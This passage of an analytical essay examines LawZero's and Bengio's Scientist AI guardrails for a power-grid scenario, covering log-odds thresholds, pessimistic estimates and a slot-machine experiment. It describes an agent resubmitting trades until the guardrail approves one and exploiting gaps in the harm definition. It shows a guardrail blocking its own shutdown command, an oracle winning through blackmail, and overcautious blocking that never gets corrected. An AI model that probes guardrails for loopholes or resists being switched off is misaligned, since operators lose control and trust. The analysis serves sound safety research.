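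One commenter replied that the danger depends on how hard a task is and how entangled it is with the real world. Another argued that even chess isn't safe if the oracle looks for the plan most likely to win an actual match. The oracle might suggest asking the grandmaster about his trip to Madrid, so that he realizes his opponent knows about an affair and he loses on purpose. Ngo agreed that highly agentic systems would do such tasks better, but he asked whether the first AI able to do a useful task would have to be highly agentic. Neither side had a way to measure which tasks require such a system.

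A guardian's safety depends heavily on who writes the plans it ranks. A chess program is safe partly because it considers only legal moves. If engineers write twelve repair schedules and the guardian ranks them, it applies less than 4 bits of selection to plans by people who all wanted the grid to work. If the software instead generates a million plans of every kind, it applies about 20 bits, and the list might include bribing a regulator or disabling a competitor's plants. Nobody can specify every action for the next twenty years, so the plan with the best forecast may be to hand the grid to an agent that watches events and reacts. Operators who followed that plan would put an agent in charge of the grid, even though the predictor they used to choose it is not an agent.

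### Blocking an output or an action

A guardrail does less than a ranking, because it only removes options that look too dangerous. LawZero's version uses log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues have the guardrail ask the predictor for the chance of a harmful event H twice. One answer, p₁, assumes that the system releases a particular output, and the other, p₀, assumes that it withholds it. The guardrail withholds the output if

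ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) ≥ α,

where α is a threshold that the designers choose. This rule treats some very different risks alike:

| Chance of harm if withheld | Chance of harm if released | Rise in percentage points | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 0.0001 | 0.69 |
| 1% | 2% | 1 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 60% | 10 | 0.41 |

With α at 0.5, the guardrail would block both doublings and allow the rise from 50% to 60%, which adds 100,000 times as much risk as the doubling from one in a million. Log-odds do make the guardrail sensitive to rare catastrophes, which matters for a system that releases millions of outputs. But the designers have to round extreme probabilities to keep the log-odds finite. If they rounded everything below 1 in 10,000 up to 1 in 10,000, the rule would treat a risk of one in a million the same as two in a million.

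Small rises can also add up. If α is 0.1 and each of 50 outputs raises the log-odds of a blackout by 0.09, the guardrail releases all of them. If their effects add, the chance of a blackout goes from 1% to 48%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They set a separate limit for a whole deployment but have to assume that the guardrail keeps within it. They suggest dividing a total risk budget among the outputs and leave the details to future work.

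### When doing nothing is dangerous

The rule measures harm against what would happen if the system gave no answer. A guardian that never answers therefore counts as perfectly safe, even if a blackout is 40% likely and a warning would prevent it. The rule would allow that warning, since releasing it lowers the risk, but it doesn't count withholding the warning as a failure.

Bengio and colleagues limit their analysis to settings where withholding is the conservative choice. They say that the threshold needs separate analysis where silence is risky, and that a system that acts needs a cautious default action. This restriction excludes many of the cases a guardian against catastrophe is meant to handle, such as the trading example, in which the reserve plants close and the engineers retire unless somebody intervenes.

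Suppose the grid is failing, and the trading system proposes cutting off one city for two hours. The chance of a continental blackout is 0.4 if nobody acts and 0.1 if the city loses power. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) tested a simpler guardrail, which blocks any action whose estimated chance of harm exceeds a fixed limit C. With C at 0.05, it would block the cut, because the 0.1 risk is over the limit, and leave the continent with a 0.4 risk. LawZero's later rule compares the cut with inaction and allows it. But if the designers had defined the harm H as any city losing power, that rule would block the cut too, because the cut makes H certain.

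Somebody therefore has to decide what happens after a block. The software might call an operator, keep the reserves running or freeze all trades. Any of these defaults can be wrong, and a guardrail can't identify the best one by rejecting the alternatives one at a time.

### Blocked actions produce no evidence

Suppose the trading system proposes 1,000 unusual trades in a month. The guardrail blocks 100 of them, and 9 of the other 900 cause faults. The operators know that 1% of the permitted trades caused faults, but they can't tell how many of the blocked trades would have.

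If the guardian overestimates an action's risk, nobody carries out the action, so the error can last indefinitely. Operators may discover an underestimate when they carry out the action, though perhaps through a disaster. Later training doesn't automatically correct overestimates, because the grid's records will contain no results for trades the guardian blocked. Letting some of those trades through at random would supply the missing results, but it wouldn't be safe.

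Evidence from related actions can fill part of the gap. If the operators learn how a transformer behaves under moderate loads, they can estimate how it would behave under a heavier one. In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues seek safety guarantees that don't depend on dangerous experiments. They list excessive caution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate actions that turn out to be harmless. A human operator could do this for routine trades, but not for an action whose safety nobody knows.

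### Listening to the most worried theory

A guardrail also needs a way to handle disagreement among theories. The 2024 paper describes a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member's theory is right, but nobody knows whose. The committee can avoid underestimating the risk by always adopting the highest estimate, whereas an average of the members' estimates may be too low if the correct member is in the minority.

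Real theories aren't equally plausible, so the guardrail has to decide how unlikely a theory can be and still count. Suppose three theories of the grid remain:

| Theory | Posterior weight | Chance that the trade causes a blackout |
|---|---|---|
| The faults are isolated | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| The faults sometimes spread | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| The faults usually spread | 0.1 | 0.40 |

The average, weighted by plausibility, is 0.061. For a pessimistic estimate, Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by weight and keep each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all those above it. (This α is a different setting from the threshold in LawZero's log-odds rule.) The guardrail then uses the highest estimate among those kept. With α at 0.2, it keeps the top two theories and estimates 0.05, while lowering α to 0.05 keeps all three and raises the estimate to 0.4.

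They prove that if

α < δ × (prior weight of the true theory),

then with probability at least 1 − δ the true chance of harm never exceeds this estimate, however much data arrives and whatever action somebody proposes. The proof rests on the fact that the true theory, having generated the data, is unlikely ever to lose most of its weight. The data don't have to be independent, which suits a grid where one week's events affect the next. But the true theory must be among those the guardian considers, and the designers need some idea of its prior weight, which they can't know without knowing which theory is true.

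The paper also gives a simpler bound for independent data from an unchanging source. Here the guardrail multiplies each theory's weight by that theory's estimate of the chance of harm, then uses the estimate from the theory with the largest product. In the table that is the third theory, at 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, so the estimate is again 0.4. After enough data, this estimate is at least as high as the true chance of harm. The theorem gives no figure for how much data is enough, and its assumption of an unchanging source doesn't fit a grid that changes over twenty years.

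Pessimism offers some protection against a malign hypothesis that predicts accurately until a false forecast would serve its goals. In the earlier example, an ordinary theory gave a 0.3 chance of a blackout and an agent-like hypothesis of equal weight gave 0.01, so averaging them roughly halved the warning. The pessimistic rule would report 0.3. But if the agent-like hypothesis kept gaining 10% a day on the ordinary theory, the ordinary theory's weight would fall below an α of 0.05 after another 31 days, and the rule would then report 0.01. The theorem protects the true theory, which may not be the ordinary one. A malign hypothesis could also do harm by exaggerating a danger, since even a little weight could let it block an action that people needed.

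### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated agent that repeatedly chose among ten options, like the arms of a slot machine. Each option had ten yes-or-no features, and its average reward depended on a hidden list of which features counted. Trying one option therefore gave the agent evidence about the others. If a reward was too high, the machine exploded and the episode ended, so the most profitable options were also the most dangerous. Episodes also ended after 25 rounds or if the guardrail rejected all ten options.

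The experiment ran 10,000 episodes for each setting. A guardrail with access to the hidden list prevented nearly all explosions when the limit C was strict, but at C = 0.1 the agent often died. A 10% chance of an explosion seems tolerable for a single action, but 25 such actions have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion. The guardrail that averaged over theories prevented every explosion at strict limits but often failed at looser ones.

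The pessimistic guardrail's performance depended heavily on α. When α was close to 0, it rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent died often. In between, it performed much like the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. There were 1,024 possible hidden lists, all equally likely at the start, so a 95% guarantee would have required an α below about 0.00005. The values of α that let the agent earn much were far too large for the theorem to give a useful guarantee.

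A realistic guardian would have to consider far more than 1,024 theories, which would push α even lower. In the experiment, pessimism didn't clearly beat the simple average at any setting, and Scientist AI is already meant to compute that average. Pessimism might still help on a real grid, where good data might rule out nearly all the frightening theories.

### Where the goal is

LawZero's guardrail makes the whole system select outputs by their predicted consequences, and Bengio and colleagues say this is intentional. The predictor estimates the chance of H, and the scaffold acts to keep that chance low. If a saboteur reversed the inequality so that the scaffold released only outputs that made a blackout more likely, the predictor's estimates would stay the same. By the relabelling test, then, the system has an aim located in the scaffold.

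LawZero wants aims there so that people can audit them, but people who can read a setting can also change it. Four settings determine how much of the world the guardian governs:

| Setting | Narrow version | Wider version | What the guardian can now block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful event | Continent-wide blackout | Serious damage to the economy | Strikes, tax changes and alarming news reports |
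| Horizon | One week | Twenty years | Plant closures and staff cuts |
| Threshold α | 0.7 | 0.05 | An action that raises a risk from 1% to 1.1% |
| Choice among correct forecasts | The forecast that commits it to least | The forecast with the least predicted harm | Nothing new, but it now picks which future its announcement brings about |

Changing the horizon can change which actions a guardrail blocks, even if the threshold and the predictor stay the same. Closing a reserve plant may have no effect on this week's blackout risk, but it might raise the chance of a blackout within twenty years from 5% to 10%. That is a rise of 0.75 in log-odds, so a guardrail with a threshold α of 0.7 would allow the closure when looking one week ahead and block it when looking twenty years ahead.

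When several forecasts would be correct once announced, Bengio and colleagues explicitly allow the scaffold to prefer the one with less predicted harm. They also allow approximate solutions, and when no correct forecast exists they suggest the one that comes closest. This tolerance gives the scaffold some influence over the outcome. If announcing a forecast p makes the chance of disaster f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p, only 0.5 is exactly correct. If the designers accept an error of 0.1 and tell the scaffold to minimize harm, it will announce 0.5625 and bring the chance of disaster down to 0.4625. If they accept an error of 0.4, it will announce 0.75 and bring the chance down to 0.35. A higher tolerance therefore lets the scaffold exaggerate its warnings more, and the designers have a good excuse for each increase.

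Officials would have reasons to widen all four. After a regional outage, leaving regional outages out of H would seem negligent. After a near miss, a lower α would look prudent. Since blocked actions produce no evidence, nobody could easily show that an earlier expansion had been unnecessary. Training the predictor without rewards for consequences doesn't restrain this process, because none of it happens in training.

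Such a system could protect itself even if no part of it wanted to survive. Suppose every command to the grid's computers passes through the guardrail, including the command to switch the guardrail off. If the predictor's honest estimate is that switching the guardrail off would raise the chance of a blackout from 1% to 2%, the log-odds rise by 0.70, and a guardrail with α at 0.5 blocks the command. A forecast and one line of code would then produce the self-preservation that Bostrom described. The operators could avoid this by giving themselves a switch that bypasses the guardrail. They could also count a loss of human control as harm, and one of LawZero's examples of H is an AI system that reduces people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down. But if blackouts and loss of control both count as harm, somebody has to decide which matters more when they conflict.

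Like "blackout", H could shift from meaning harm that has happened to meaning harm that somebody has recorded. The 2024 paper treats these meanings as rival theories that make the same predictions until the recording fails, after which the data favour the recorded-harm theory. A guardrail that keeps both theories and acts on whichever gives the higher probability of harm could block the first attempt to tamper with the records, provided that the actual-harm theory treats tampering as harmful. A guardrail that averages the theories might let the attempt through if it gave the actual-harm theory little weight.

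### Building agents on the predictor

Bengio and colleagues concede that a scaffold may query an untrusted AI agent as well as the guardrail, and that the whole system may then be agentic even though the predictor isn't. For the power grid, an agent would propose trades and the guardrail would block the dangerous ones. The paper leaves designing such agents for later and lists safety cases for them among its next steps.

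It does set conditions for a related step, letting the system use tools such as databases and simulations. The system may use a tool to reduce the error in its current answer, and may use the results only as information for that question. Any learned component that picks the tools should be judged by whether it makes the predictor more accurate, never by what it achieves in the world. These conditions would let a guardian look up a maintenance log, but they wouldn't cover an agent that trades electricity, because its purpose is to achieve something in the world.

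An agent also tests the guardrail in a way that ordinary questions don't, because it can keep proposing actions until one is approved. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one dangerous trade in 1,000. If an agent submits 1,024 different dangerous trades and the errors are independent, it has a 64% chance of getting at least one approved. An agent that learned from each rejection would probably need fewer attempts. In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues list as an unsolved problem how to make sure that the agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimate. LawZero's safety theorem doesn't solve this problem, because it addresses whether training produces a dangerous predictor, and a harmless predictor can still miss some dangers.

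Optimization can also exploit gaps in the definition of harm, H. The 2026 paper says that H doesn't have to be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis. That is reasonable while the system only answers questions. But the paper also says that specifying H well enough to withstand optimization would "arguably already solve the alignment problem", and an agent searching for profitable trades that the guardrail permits would be optimizing against H. If H covers only continental blackouts, the agent may find a trade that blacks out a dozen cities one after another.

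Operators could limit the pressure by counting rejected proposals and shutting the agent down after a few, or by letting it choose only from trades that engineers have described in advance. Both would make it slower and less profitable. More importantly, the design weakens the argument for putting agency in the scaffold, which was that people could read the system's aims there. They can still read H, α and the horizon, but if the agent is an ordinary trained network, its own aims are again in weights that nobody can read.
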